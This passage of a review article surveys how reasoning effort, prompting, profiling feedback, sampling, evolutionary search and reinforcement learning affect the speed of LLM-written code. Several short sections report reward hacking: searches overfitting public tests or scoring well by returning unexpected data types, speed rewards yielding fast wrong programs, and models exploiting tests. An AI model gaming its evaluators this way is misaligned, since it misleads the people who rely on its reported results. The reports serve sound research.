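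Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with using only the highest tested effort. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt, and the method needs a reliable check, such as a good set of tests.

### Effort curves for the newest models

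The newest models' curves differ in shape. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the kind of data work large companies do, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 21.1 to 26.3, then fell to 24.4. All 65 runs that filled the context window were from Qwen, which has a shorter window than the others, so its decline may partly reflect that limit.

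*Bench the Weights* (2026), in which agents debug neural networks, found no consistent direction.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high. Such a large dip at medium effort is hard to explain except by chance. Opus 5.5's two runs at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, a wider gap than the one between any two of its effort levels. Only Sonnet 5.5's rise has an obvious explanation, which is that the model stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at the two lower settings and after 15 to 18 at the two higher ones.

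The best effort setting can also change between versions of a model. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve other language models through further training, found that GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium effort. GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort, although it used 2.8 times as many tokens.

### Does longer thinking give faster programs?

None of these curves measures how efficiently the code runs. A model might use extra thinking to find a better algorithm or to check a slow program repeatedly. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) breaks down one chain of thought by Qwen3-32B, which wrote 7,430 tokens of thinking before a correct 12-line program. The model used about 1,500 of those tokens to select a method and about 2,900 to revise the code.

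In PerfArena, Rua and colleagues compared 13 models and found no significant relation between the number of tokens a model wrote and the speed of its programs, on either the LeetCode problems or the heavier programs. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Model | Tokens per correct LeetCode solution | LeetCode win rate for speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 307 | 47% |
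| GPT-6 Astra | 321 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 368 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 584 | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2,332 | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6,494 | 53% |

Astra wrote the fastest programs with a twentieth of GLM's tokens. It used an average of 321 tokens, including the program itself, which leaves little room for a chain of thought, so a model can write fast code for familiar problems almost without reasoning. The heavier programs took more tokens, but Astra still led, using 1,458 per correct solution.

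This result is weak evidence of what would happen if Astra thought for longer. The models differ in size, training and token vocabulary, and any of these could hide an effect of reasoning length. Thirteen models are again too few to rule out a moderate relation.

Kong, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ConCuR*, come closer by using a single model, Kevin-32B. It wrote 90,810 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), five for each of 18,162 tasks. Among the 24,136 correct kernels, the correlation between reasoning length and speedup over a standard implementation was −0.047, so length accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in speedup. But this correlation pools tasks that differ in both how much reasoning they need and how much speedup they allow. Pooling made long chains look harmful in the invented example, and here it could hide an effect in either direction.

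Some curves plot program speed against compute for a single model, but the extra compute goes into more attempts or more steps instead of longer chains of thought. In *REASONING COMPILER* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made part of a language model run 7.07 times as fast after trying 18 versions, and 9.98 times as fast after 579. *GSO* (2025) tested o4-mini and Claude 3.5 on speeding up existing software. Running several attempts in parallel worked better than giving one attempt more steps, but returns diminished after eight attempts.

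Testing one model at several reasoning effort levels and measuring how efficiently its programs run would answer the question much more directly. No such experiment appears to have been published. Like other efficiency comparisons, it would need large inputs and several programs per problem, and it would have to compare speeds only on problems that the model solves at every effort level.

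## Can prompting, feedback or search lead a model to a faster algorithm?

A user who can't retrain a model can still ask it for faster code, show it how its programs ran, or have it write many programs and keep the best. These methods range from adding a few words to a prompt to making thousands of model calls.

### Asking for efficient code

Kadam tested Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4 with and without an instruction that listed the qualities the code should have, including efficiency. With one call per task, all four models scored lower on EvalPerf when given the instruction, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. The smaller drops could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the instruction helped.

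Asking models for energy-efficient code has worked no better. *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026) cites earlier work in which such requests left energy efficiency about the same or made it worse, depending on the language and the problem. One study in Kadam's review found no consistent savings across six models and three kinds of hardware.

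Naming a complexity class gives the model a more definite goal, but the model may still miss it. In BigO(Bench), models often wrote a faster program than the prompt required, and a further instruction to optimize lowered their scores. In an example from *EFFI-LEARNER* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the model's program was too slow. The task was to find the one number that appears only once in a list where every other number appears twice, using linear time and constant extra space, but the model's first program took quadratic time.

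### Returning a profile

Huang and colleagues' EffiLearner shows the model where its program spends time and memory. The model writes a program, which runs on a set of open tests. If it passes, two profilers record the time spent on each line and the memory in use there. The model then receives the task, a test case, its program and both profiles, and rewrites the program to reduce the overhead. This repeats up to five times, and a separate set of private tests checks the result.

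In the example, the first program went through the list and counted how often each number occurred, stopping at a count of one. It took 31 milliseconds, and the profile showed that the counting line took 99% of that time. The model's revised program combined all the numbers with XOR, an operation on binary digits that gives zero for two equal numbers, so each pair cancels out and leaves the number that occurs once. For the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 2, the running result is 4, 5, 7, 6, 4. The new program took 0.11 milliseconds and was 277 times as fast.

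Typical gains were much smaller. On EffiBench, the average running time of GPT-4's programs fell from 0.31 to 0.28 seconds (9.7%), and that of programs by an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.36 to 0.28 seconds (22.2%). The largest reported cut, 87.1%, was for StarCoder2-15B, but that average covers only about four programs, because the model solved 0.7% of the 1,000 problems before the revisions and 0.4% after them.

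Huang and colleagues also tested how much detail the feedback needs. The table gives average running times in seconds.

| Feedback given to the model | CodeLlama-70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Only a request to improve efficiency | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Total time and memory | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Time and memory for each line | 0.47 | 0.28 |

CodeLlama made its programs slower unless it had a profile. GPT-3.5 Turbo got half of its speedup from a plain request without a profile, but those revisions also doubled the programs' memory use, summed over the run. With the full profile, memory use fell by 92%.

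Profiles also help newer models. In *EffiPair*, Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) reran EffiLearner on ENAMEL, where a score of 100 matches the expert's solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's score rose from 58.7 to 73.1, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 57.8 to 70.4. But on EvalPerf, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80.3 to 74.3 with EffiLearner.

### A new algorithm or a smaller constant?

A program can get faster without using a better algorithm. If the model had kept the counting method instead of switching to XOR, but counted each distinct number only once, every paired number would have needed one pass through the list instead of two. That would have halved the work, but the running time would still have been quadratic.

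The table compares the two revisions in the worst case, where the single number comes last. It assumes 10 nanoseconds per comparison while counting and 50 nanoseconds per XOR step. The list lengths are rounded, since the actual length is always odd.

| Length of list | Original | Count each number once | XOR | Speedup from counting once | Speedup from XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 µs | 0.5 µs | 0.5 µs | 2 | 2 |
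| 1,000 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 0.05 ms | 2 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 50 s | 5 ms | 2 | 20,000 |

On the shortest list, the revisions look equally good. As the list grows, the speedup from counting once stays at 2, while the speedup from XOR keeps rising.

The size of a speedup on a single input doesn't show whether a model found a faster algorithm either. In another of Huang and colleagues' cases, the original program searched outward from a starting state until it reached a goal. The revision was seven times as fast because it used a different algorithm, which searched from both ends at once. Hajizadeh and Jana describe a larger speedup, from 900 to 100 milliseconds, which DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash achieved by keeping six running values in separate variables instead of a table. That change looks smaller and probably reduced only the constant factor in the running time.

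Most studies in this area report speedups on fixed test inputs, so their results don't show how often feedback leads to an algorithm in a better complexity class.

### Comparing faster and slower candidates

A profile shows a model which part of its program is slow, but not what to write instead. Hajizadeh and Jana's method, EffiPair, adds a comparison between two of the model's own programs.

The model writes three programs from the same prompt. The method tests and profiles them, then picks the fastest correct one. For contrast, it also picks the slowest correct program with a similar structure. It measures similarity by comparing how often each kind of syntax element, such as a loop or a function call, occurs in each program. If the two programs share most of their structure, their few differences are likely to explain the gap in speed.

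The model receives the task, both programs and a short summary of their profiles, which lists up to five of the most time-consuming function calls. It writes a new program, which joins the pool. After two rounds, the method returns the fastest correct program in the pool, so a slower or incorrect revision can't replace a better earlier program.

EffiPair scored higher than every earlier method that Hajizadeh and Jana tested, with all three models and on all three benchmarks in their main comparison. On ENAMEL, it raised DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's score to 77.6, from 56.4 for a single program written from a plain prompt. It raised GPT-5 mini's score from 56.2 to 72.5, and GPT-4o mini's from 49.8 to 59.7.

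LLM4EFFI, one of the earlier methods, aims more directly at better algorithms by having the model propose several, implement them, and choose among the results. With DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, it scored 75.9 on ENAMEL, close to EffiPair's score, but used about 45,000 tokens per task, compared with EffiPair's 5,200. With GPT-4o mini, it scored only 42.5, below the plain prompt, partly because fewer of its programs were correct.

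### Keeping the fastest of several programs

Some of EffiPair's gain comes from writing three programs and choosing the fastest. This method, best-of-n by running time, samples n programs, discards those that fail the tests, and keeps the fastest of the rest, without giving the model any feedback.

Best-of-n can find only algorithms that the model already writes some of the time. If one program in ten uses the faster algorithm, five samples have a 41% chance of including it, and 50 samples have a 99.5% chance. If only one in 10,000 uses it, 50 samples have a 0.5% chance.

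Hajizadeh and Jana compared best-of-five with EffiPair, which also makes five calls to the model (three for the first programs and two for revisions). The table gives ENAMEL scores.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled program | 65.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| Fastest of three | 71.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Fastest of five | 72.6 | 85.2 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
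| Fastest of three, then revised without a profile | 75.1 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Fastest of three, then revised with its profile | 79.1 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| EffiPair | 80.3 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 73.9 |

Going from three samples to five added 1.1 to 1.7 points, while using those two extra calls for EffiPair's revisions added 5.4 to 8.7 points. Nearly all of that gain is available without the paired comparison. Revising the fastest program with its own profile scored within 1.2 points of EffiPair for every model, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

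The comparison isn't quite equal, because revision prompts are longer than the original ones. Judging by the token counts for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, EffiPair uses about 40% more tokens than five independent samples would. EffiPair also had unusually good tests, since on ENAMEL the check for correct programs used 16 of the 20 test cases that determined the final score.

The advantage almost disappeared on existing software. On 125 tasks from SWE-Perf, choosing the fastest first attempt improved running time by 1.21% on average, and the best version of EffiPair improved it by 1.24%. SWE-Perf may be too noisy to reveal a modest advantage. A study cited by Kadam reran the benchmark's official improvements on four types of machine, and only 11 of the 140 tasks met the benchmark's validity rules every time.

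### Kadam's comparison at equal budgets

Most methods come with an evaluation by their own designers, often against a single program from the same model. Kadam instead tested, in one setting, 66 published techniques for improving code: 22 for efficiency, 29 for security, and 15 for readability and maintainability. Ten of them retrain the model, and the rest leave its weights unchanged.

All the techniques used Gemma 4 31B, the same benchmarks and at most 16 model calls per task. The main baseline was best-of-n, which averaged 4.2 calls. Some techniques use far more calls than others, so Kadam also ran best-of-n with two, three, five and eight calls, and the overall results changed little. The budgets match the number of calls but not the number of tokens, and they exclude any training.

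Only one of the 66 techniques beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 did significantly worse. Kadam would expect about two wins by chance. The one that won, CodeChain, targets maintainability, so none of the 22 techniques that target efficiency significantly beat best-of-n on EvalPerf, the main efficiency measure.

This result is worse for them than it may seem, because Kadam's best-of-n didn't select for speed. It discarded programs that failed the public tests and ranked the rest by the number of problems that code analyzers found. The filtering may still have raised its EvalPerf score, because EvalPerf gives incorrect programs no credit.

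The efficiency techniques Kadam tested looked much better on running time than on instruction counts. All 22 produced faster programs than a single call to the model on EffiBench, but only 9 improved the EvalPerf score, which uses instruction counts.

Instruction counts are less noisy than times, but noise alone can't explain the gap, since only 2 of the 44 techniques with other aims produced faster programs on EffiBench. The two benchmarks also contain different problems, which may account for some of the gap. The results therefore don't show that the same programs became faster without using fewer instructions.

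Kadam's results are compatible with EffiPair's. On EvalPerf, EffiPair's revisions raised the score of the fastest of three programs by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Kadam's typical margin of error on that benchmark was 3.2 points, too large to detect such a gain. EffiPair's larger gains were on ENAMEL, which Kadam didn't use.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search combines many samples with feedback. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, the user describes the problem and supplies an initial program, which can be naive. The user also provides an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new program.

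*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's search loop. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes. The system compiles and evaluates the new programs, then adds the best correct ones to the database for later rounds. It may divide the programs into separate groups, or keep the best program of each of several types, to keep the search from settling on one approach too early.

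Several open systems follow the same approach. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which language models to use. These systems normally produce each program with a single model request. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces that request with an agent that can run its own experiments before submitting a program to the evaluator.

Such searches have found algorithms better than any known before. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications, along with data-center scheduling and the training of language models. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method published by Volker Strassen in 1969 reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices,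 this lowers the complexity class from about O(n^2.81) to O(n^2.79). (Other known algorithms have still lower classes, but their constant factors are too large for practical use.)

Many other successes involve better answers rather than faster programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a mode in which AlphaEvolve improves programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program gets a fixed amount of time and is scored on the best object it finds.

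A higher score doesn't always mean a new algorithm. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) found that coding agents working on a scheduling problem called PFSP reorganized the search, changed its main operations and wrote new solvers that clearly beat the human-designed ones in the comparison. When working on EAX, a mature and complex algorithm, all four agents kept the core method and mostly changed settings and supporting steps. Simple manual changes to the settings could also improve on the original EAX.

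*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems on 16 mathematics and programming tasks. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels exactly matched a person's for about three-quarters of a sample of edits. The most common edits changed numerical settings, but edits to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

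### What long searches have that short ones lack

The successful searches differ from the methods in Kadam's comparison in three ways. First, their evaluators are more reliable. For matrix multiplication, an evaluator can check with algebra that a method is correct for all matrices, and can count its multiplications exactly, so the search can't select a program because of timing noise or an error that the tests missed.

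With a weaker evaluator, a search can favour programs that score well without being better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mentions programs that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for contest problems on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

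Long searches also make many more attempts. Kadam allowed 16 calls per task, whereas the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied averaged about 150, and even those are short for the field. Because later attempts build on earlier ones, a search can reach a program that the model would almost never write in one step. But many attempts don't contribute to the best program, which in the typical run on a mathematics task was only six edits away from the initial one.

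This much effort is worthwhile only for code that uses a lot of processor time. At $0.04 per processor-hour, as in the earlier break-even example, a search that costs $1,000 has to save 25,000 processor-hours to recover its cost. A 1% improvement to software that keeps 10,000 processors busy would save that much in about ten days. A script that runs for a minute each night on one processor uses too little time to recover the cost, even with a perfect algorithm.

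## Can training lead a model to write faster algorithms?

Sampling and search take extra compute for every program because they don't change the model. Training takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once, and afterwards the model may write faster code on its first attempt. Developers have tried fine-tuning models on efficient programs, training them on pairs of faster and slower programs, and reinforcement learning with running time in the reward.

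### Imitating efficient programs

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a set of example answers more likely. In the BigO(Bench) study, Chambon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 20,000 human solutions to 2,000 contest problems, with ten solutions for each complexity class of a problem. They wanted to teach the model to write a program in whichever complexity class the prompt asked for.

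The share of problems where the model met every time target fell from 3.1% to 1.2%, or from about ten of the 311 test problems to four. The model also got worse at programming in general, solving 23.2% of the problems with no target, down from 29.6%. That loss alone would have lowered the time-target score to around 2%, so it explains roughly half of the drop.

Chambon and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach this kind of reasoning well. But the training examples included as many programs from a problem's slow classes as from its fast ones, so the experiment tested whether a model can control complexity, not whether it can learn to write faster programs from fast examples.

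In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, the Qwen team at Alibaba had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write many programs, then fine-tuned it on the fastest correct one for each problem. On Mercury's LeetCode problems, pass@1 rose from 77.2% to 83.2%, but the Beyond score for efficiency fell from 74.8 to 66.4. The team's explanation is that on hard problems the model's few correct programs are often brute-force ones. In those cases even the fastest program is slow, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write more like it.

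### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model two answers to the same problem and trains it to favor one of them. For a faster and a slower program, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(fast) / π₀(fast)) − log(π(slow) / π₀(slow))])

Here π is a program's probability under the model being trained and π₀ is its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the faster program gains probability relative to the slower one.

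If both programs in every pair are correct, the loss does not discourage incorrect programs. The Qwen team therefore mixed these speed pairs with pairs of one correct and one incorrect program.

| Share of speed pairs | EvalPerf efficiency | EvalPerf pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.6 | 77.5% |
| None | 84.6 | 87.2% |
| Half | 87.6 | 81.9% |
| All | 84.8 | 74.7% |

Training only on speed pairs made the model's code less correct than before, and no more efficient than code from a model trained only on correctness. On Mercury, no mixture in these tests raised the Beyond score above the untrained model's. DPO has the same limit as imitation, since its pairs contain only algorithms that someone put into the training data.

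### A reward for speed

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from programs it writes during training. Suppose it writes one wrong program and three correct ones that run in 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds. As in the two-sum example, a reward for correctness alone gives all three correct programs the same GRPO score.

The Qwen team's reward adds a speed bonus. The slowest correct program in the group gets 1, the fastest gets up to 2, and the others fall in between on a logarithmic scale. A program that fails a test gets 0. The team measures speed by counting processor instructions, but the table applies the same formula to running time, with natural logarithms.

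| Program | Correctness reward | GRPO score | Reward with speed bonus | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| 200 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.51 |
| 400 ms | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | −0.17 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.52 |

The bonus reinforces the fastest program most. It also makes the 400-millisecond program slightly less likely, even though that program is correct.

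Suppose the test inputs are so small that the three programs take only 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds, and delays on the computer add 30, 5 and 12 milliseconds. The measured times are then 31, 7 and 16 milliseconds. The fastest program's score drops from +1.18 to −0.15, while the second-fastest gets +1.21. Training would then push the model away from the fastest algorithm.

GRPO can also magnify tiny timing errors. If four equally fast, correct programs appear to take 100, 101, 102 and 103 milliseconds, their rewards differ by at most 0.03, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into scores from about +1.3 to −1.3, as large as if the programs' speeds differed greatly. The Qwen team suspects that this is why correctness declined late in training with GRPO. Correctness held up better with RLOO, a related method that compares each reward with the average of the others.

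### Making the timing reliable

In July 2026, Chambon and colleagues published the most thorough test of such rewards, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They began with 12,275 contest problems and had a language model write programs that generate new test inputs, keeping a test only if human solutions agreed on the output. After filtering, 2,723 problems remained, with about 430,000 new tests for correctness and 350,000 larger ones for speed. For 1,302 of these problems, correct human solutions varied enough in running time to be worth ranking. They trained on 1,000 of these and tested on the other 302.

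Larger inputs alone didn't make the speed measurements reliable. When programs ran on the same machines as the training, rerunning unchanged code moved its rank among the human solutions by 41 percentage points on average. Chambon and colleagues therefore ran programs on a separate cluster and corrected for periods when the cluster was slow. They also ranked programs separately on each of a problem's speed tests (about 122 on average) and averaged the ranks, so that a delay in one run mattered less.

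Their most successful reward gives a program +1 if it is correct and its average rank is in the fastest 30% of human solutions, and −1 otherwise. In the example with four programs, if only the 100-millisecond program were in the fastest 30%, the other two correct programs would earn the same reward as the wrong one. Chambon and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying small differences.

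### Results of the speed reward

They trained CWM 32B, a coding model from Meta, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, which they had first fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct, and the share that also ranked among the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions.

| Model and reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
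| Qwen 7B, correctness, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 7B, average running time, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 7B, fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 32B, correctness, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 32B, correctness, new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 32B, fastest 30% | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| CWM 32B, correctness, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
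| CWM 32B, correctness, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, fastest 30% | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

With the speed reward, 72% of CWM's correct programs were in the fastest half, compared with 44% after ordinary training. This 28-point gain is far larger than the variation between training runs, which changes the difference between two models by about 2 points. The obvious approach of rewarding a shorter average running time helped much less.

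Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as stable, which is true compared with training on the original tests. Compared with training for correctness on the same new tests, Qwen 32B's correctness was 4.3 points lower. A version of the reward that gave partial credit to slower correct programs avoided nearly all of that loss, scoring 59.6% for correctness and 36.3% for the fastest half.

A much simpler method came close. Trained with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward and a limit of half a second per test, Qwen 7B reached 47.3% correct and 29.4% in the fastest half. With a two-second limit, only 22.1% were in the fastest half. A developer with large tests and a well-chosen time limit may therefore not need to rank programs against human solutions.

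Training runs with the speed reward took at most about 5% longer than correctness training on the same tests, and the models' chains of thought were about the same length.

Chambon and colleagues also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. They sampled 20 programs per problem from each model and compared the speed of the models' median passing programs. Excluding ties, speed-trained CWM was faster than ordinarily trained CWM in 82.9% of comparisons. Better tests account for much of that advantage, since CWM trained only for correctness on the new tests was already faster in 69.3%.

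The speed-trained model's fastest program of 20 beat the ordinary model's fastest of 20 in 66.3% of comparisons. Training thus kept an advantage even when the ordinary model used best-of-n, which was hard to beat in Kadam's comparison.

Correctness on LiveCodeBench fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points in all three models. For CWM the loss was mostly on hard problems, where pass@1 dropped from 29.8% to 25.8%. The researchers had removed the time limits from this test, so slow programs passed. CWM still solved nearly as many problems when it had ten tries (pass@10 went from 66.3% to 65.6%).

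### Better algorithms or smaller constants?

To find out what CWM had learned, Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest of its 20 programs with the fastest of the ordinary model's 20 on each of the 302 test problems. The speed-trained model's program was measurably faster on 200 problems and the ordinary model's on 24. The language model gpt-oss-120b then classified the differences in 174 cases.

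| How the speed-trained model won | Share of classified pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster reading of input or printing of output | 47% |
| Other constant-factor changes | 34% |
| Refined algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Entirely different algorithm | 1% |

In a separate judgment, the speed-trained model's program was in a better complexity class than the ordinary model's in 13% of all pairs and 25% of pairs on hard problems, so training did lead to some better algorithms. The fastest human solutions were in a better class than the ordinary model's programs in 22% of pairs.

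These shares are approximate. The judge could identify the faster program only 68% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the cases it couldn't classify include more of the interesting changes. It also judged complexity by reading the code, without measuring it.

A large share of the gains comes from input and output tricks, which limits their practical value. Contest programs read their data as text, so reading it faster helps on every problem. A function in a larger program usually receives its data already in memory, so it gains nothing from the same trick.

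### Afterburner

In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to improve existing programs. The model receives a problem, a program and its measured performance, and writes a new version. If the new version is better, it becomes the starting point for the next round. The reward is the sum of three parts: one for the correct format, one for correctness (highest for repairing a broken program and lowest for breaking a working one), and one for the relative reduction in time, memory or both.

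Du and colleagues applied fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO to the same small model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Their speed score is the average percentage of human solutions that a program matches or beats. To separate speed from correctness, the last column shows this score divided by pass@1, assuming failed programs score zero.

| Model | Pass@1 | Speed score | Speed score of passing programs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
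| Before training, one attempt | 28.0% | 12.4 | about 44 |
| Fine-tuned, after 4 rounds | 48.3% | 26.6 | about 55 |
| DPO, after 4 rounds | 51.7% | 28.5 | about 55 |
| GRPO, after 4 rounds | 57.0% | 40.8 | about 72 |

The GRPO version kept improving and reached a pass@1 of 61.7% and a speed score of 45.2 after ten rounds, while the fine-tuned version hardly changed. Part of the GRPO version's advantage depends on feedback at the time of use. Without the performance measurements, its speed score after four rounds was 34.2.

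Its results also became more uneven. After eight rounds, 8.0% of its programs were faster than every human solution, up from 0.7% before training, but 7.3% were slower than every human solution, up from 0.3%. The rise in slow programs is partly because the trained model solved more problems, but even among programs that passed, the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%. Of all the trained model's programs, 10.3% used more memory than every human solution. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring more unusual approaches.

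### Why might rewards work where imitation fails?

Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples to imitate, while reinforcement learning can reinforce a fast program that the model writes only once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning also works on the model's own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every line in a fast program equally, though perhaps only two lines make it fast. Reinforcement learning with a speed reward compares the model's programs with each other, so over many groups of attempts, the changes that make programs faster stand out.

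Some of the GRPO version of Afterburner's lead could come from reasoning before writing each program instead of from the reward. This version first learned from about 2,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that included reasoning, and it then wrote out its own reasoning before each program. The fine-tuned version's examples contained only a target program.

Imitation does sometimes work. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites EffiCoder, a project in which fine-tuning on carefully selected fast solutions improved both correctness and efficiency. BigO(Bench) has no matching experiment that rewards a model for meeting complexity targets, so its negative result doesn't show that rewards would have done better on that task.

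### Fast but wrong programs

A program that skips most of the work can be very fast. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for a correct answer and up to 0.5 more for speed. A wrong program that stops after 10 milliseconds could score 0.5, as much as the slow correct program in the earlier example. When Chambon and colleagues added the two parts this way, Qwen 7B's correctness fell to between 36% and 42%. It fell to zero when they rewarded speed alone.

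Most designs now reward speed only in correct programs. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a further safeguard for agents whose reward depends on time. Every failed run counts as having used the full time limit and receives a penalty of −10, so an agent can't gain by failing quickly.

If only correct programs earn a reward, the model gets no guidance when all its programs fail. Jing and colleagues therefore rank failures. A program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that crashes gets 0.05, and one that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. Any correct program gets at least 0.15, and its score rises as its running time moves from that of a simple baseline toward that of an expert's solution. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 performance-critical tasks in six languages and tested it on 306 tasks of different kinds.

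| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | As fast as the expert | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| Staged reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from writing programs that work. But compared with correctness training, the staged reward mainly made the programs faster. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

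Rewards can also conflict when many are combined. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, including up to 0.20 for being faster than a reference solution and up to 0.30 for having a similar code structure. A program with a different, faster algorithm could therefore lose more reward for structure than it gains for speed. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with ordinary GRPO, the share of its correct programs that were faster than the reference fell from 59% to 40%.

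Hu and colleagues are concerned that a reward with a large range dominates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. They replace the standard deviation with a quantity based on the correlations between rewards. This raised the share to 47% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, still below its starting point, and from 45% to 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The percentages are unreliable because these models solved so few problems, with the smallest solving about nine of 228.

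### Exploiting the tests

A model can also earn rewards by exploiting the tests, as some programs did in PerfArena. Kadam's review describes reinforcement learning that optimized a single quality measure and produced trivial code. A model that sees the same problems repeatedly could also memorize the answers to particular tests. Chambon and colleagues went through their training problems about 30 times, but memorized answers couldn't explain gains on the 302 problems kept for testing. Their models did learn to leave out class wrappers and other structure that slowed the program slightly but that other software might need to call it.

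### Larger inputs and other languages

Small test inputs can hide slow algorithms. Training with them also leads a model to write more slow algorithms, as *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found by training copies of the same model with different limits on the size of the test inputs. On hard problems, copies trained on small inputs more often wrote programs that ran out of time or memory in the full tests, while copies trained on large inputs more often wrote programs that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed about the same, so stricter tests mainly changed the kind of failure.

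Their remedy uses the slow model as a warning. They take the difference between the weights of the model trained on all tests and those of the one trained on small tests, and add it to the former:

new weights = strict + (strict − loose)

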